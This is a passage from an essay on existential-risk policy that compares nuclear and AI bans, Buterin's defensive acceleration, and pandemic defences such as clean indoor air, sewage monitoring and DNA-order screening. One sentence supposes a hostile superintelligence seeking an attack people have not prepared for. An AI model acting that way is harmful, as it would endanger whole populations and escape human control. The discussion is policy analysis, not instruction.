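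The nuclear part of the case depends on how likely nuclear war is if countries keep their nuclear weapons, and the essay doesn't give that probability. The essay suggests a third world war without nuclear weapons might kill over 90 million people, and a nuclear one could kill billions. Suppose a nuclear war would kill three billion, and abolishing nuclear weapons would make the conventional war certain. Keeping the weapons would then save lives on average only if the chance of nuclear war were below 3%.

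The essay's AI examples don't fully support its conclusion, because gene editing, protein prediction and better reading of X-rays all came from systems far short of superintelligence. The essay replies that stopping superintelligence would mean stunting AI in general, but a ban that exempted medical systems would lead to fewer deaths than a general one. The remaining argument is close to Bostrom's calculation for people alive today, which often favours a delay of months or years if safety research is fast.

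The two positions would lead to different conclusions if circumstances changed. The Quillette writer should welcome a world government that raced to develop AI medicine, but Thiel would be horrified by it. If every country chose to ban superintelligence, with no global enforcement, Thiel's only remaining objection would be about stagnation, while the Quillette writer would object as strongly as before. Other supporters of rapid progress deny that the danger is serious. The scientist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, compares them to a cancer patient who decides to "choose optimism" and carries on as though nothing were wrong.

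### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a way to avoid the choice in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. Under "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, people would speed up technologies that favor defense over attack, preferring ones that work without central control. The idea resembles Bostrom's older principle of differential technological development, which is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Buterin mainly emphasizes speeding up protective technologies, because slowing down dangerous ones usually requires an authority with the power to stop people.

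Clean indoor air is a good example. Ventilation and filters remove airborne germs, and some ultraviolet lamps kill them. Suppose each infected person infects three others, 70% of infections happen through shared indoor air, and cleaner air prevents 80% of those. Each infected person then infects

3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 1.32 others.

The outbreak still grows, but far more slowly. If it starts with 100 people and each round of infection takes five days, the tenth round infects about 5.9 million people in ordinary air and about 1,600 in clean air.

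Slower growth also makes early detection more useful. If better monitoring, such as testing sewage for new germs, detects an outbreak when a tenth as many people have it, the warning comes about ten days earlier in ordinary air and about six weeks earlier in clean air. If doctors then isolate enough patients to prevent a quarter of the remaining infections, each infected person infects an average of 0.99 others and the outbreak shrinks.

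Sewage monitoring and air filters work without anyone having to identify the attacker. A sewage sample mixes waste from thousands of people, so it can reveal a germ without revealing who carries it. A city also benefits from its own air filters even if other countries refuse to install any, whereas Bostrom's surveillance system can fail if a single state opts out. A dictator who inherited the filters would gain almost nothing from them.

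Defensive technology still needs some government. Nielsen argues that markets supply safety well when the danger is immediate and obvious to the customer. Sales of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, never recovered after three crashes, and rival companies learned to build safer aircraft. Markets do much worse when the benefits go to other people. A landlord who installs filters pays the whole cost, but many of the people the filters protect live elsewhere in the city. Cities and countries could fix this themselves with building codes or subsidies.

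### Threats that defences can't meet

Clean air wouldn't stop every pandemic. If each infected person would normally infect ten others, the same measures would only reduce that to 4.4. Filters do nothing against germs that spread through food, water or insects. A germ that caused no symptoms for months could infect most people before anyone fell ill, unless the monitoring recognized it as dangerous.

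This kind of defence does not work against every threat. No filter protects a city from a nuclear strike, and a hostile superintelligence could look for an attack that people had not prepared for. Nielsen uses the term "recipes for ruin" for simple, cheap instructions that would let an ordinary person do catastrophic damage. He calls a recipe "dominant" if it is extremely hard to defend against, no matter what other technology exists. One example would be a cheap way to create a large black hole on Earth, though he finds this implausible. He is more worried about self-replicating machines that are easy to make and hard to stop. The only likely protection against such threats is to prevent their development, which again raises the problem of who would do that.

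Buterin conceded something similar in a follow-up essay in January 2025. In case liability rules proved too weak, he suggested a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two, to gain time at a critical moment. Such a cut would be a temporary global control.

Defensive work can also create new dangers. Nielsen cites a project to find animal viruses that could cause pandemics and publish them ranked by threat, which would give a terrorist a list of ideas. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, and the FBI later concluded that they were sent by Bruce Ivins, an Army biodefence researcher who had helped with the investigation. Some technologies are hard to classify. Nielsen argues that work to make AI systems do what users want, which looks defensive, also makes the systems more attractive to customers and so speeds up the development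 of more dangerous ones.

Nielsen therefore expects that lasting safety will probably require more surveillance, and asks whether people could design it to protect liberal values. His example is DNA synthesis, in which companies make genetic material to order. Companies that handle about 80% of this work voluntarily check orders against known pathogens, but customers can easily evade the checks. A better system could screen encrypted orders without revealing to the screening service what a customer was making. It could also keep encrypted records, which an independent authority would unlock with something like a search warrant if a new pathogen appeared. Nielsen calls such surveillance "an idea of last resort".

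Defences can nevertheless reduce how much control is worth accepting. A global authority that cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 2%, like the halt in the earlier example, would be worth up to about an 8% risk of permanent tyranny. If pandemics accounted for four of those ten percentage points, and clean air, monitoring and vaccines first removed three of them, the authority would be worth a risk of only about 5%.
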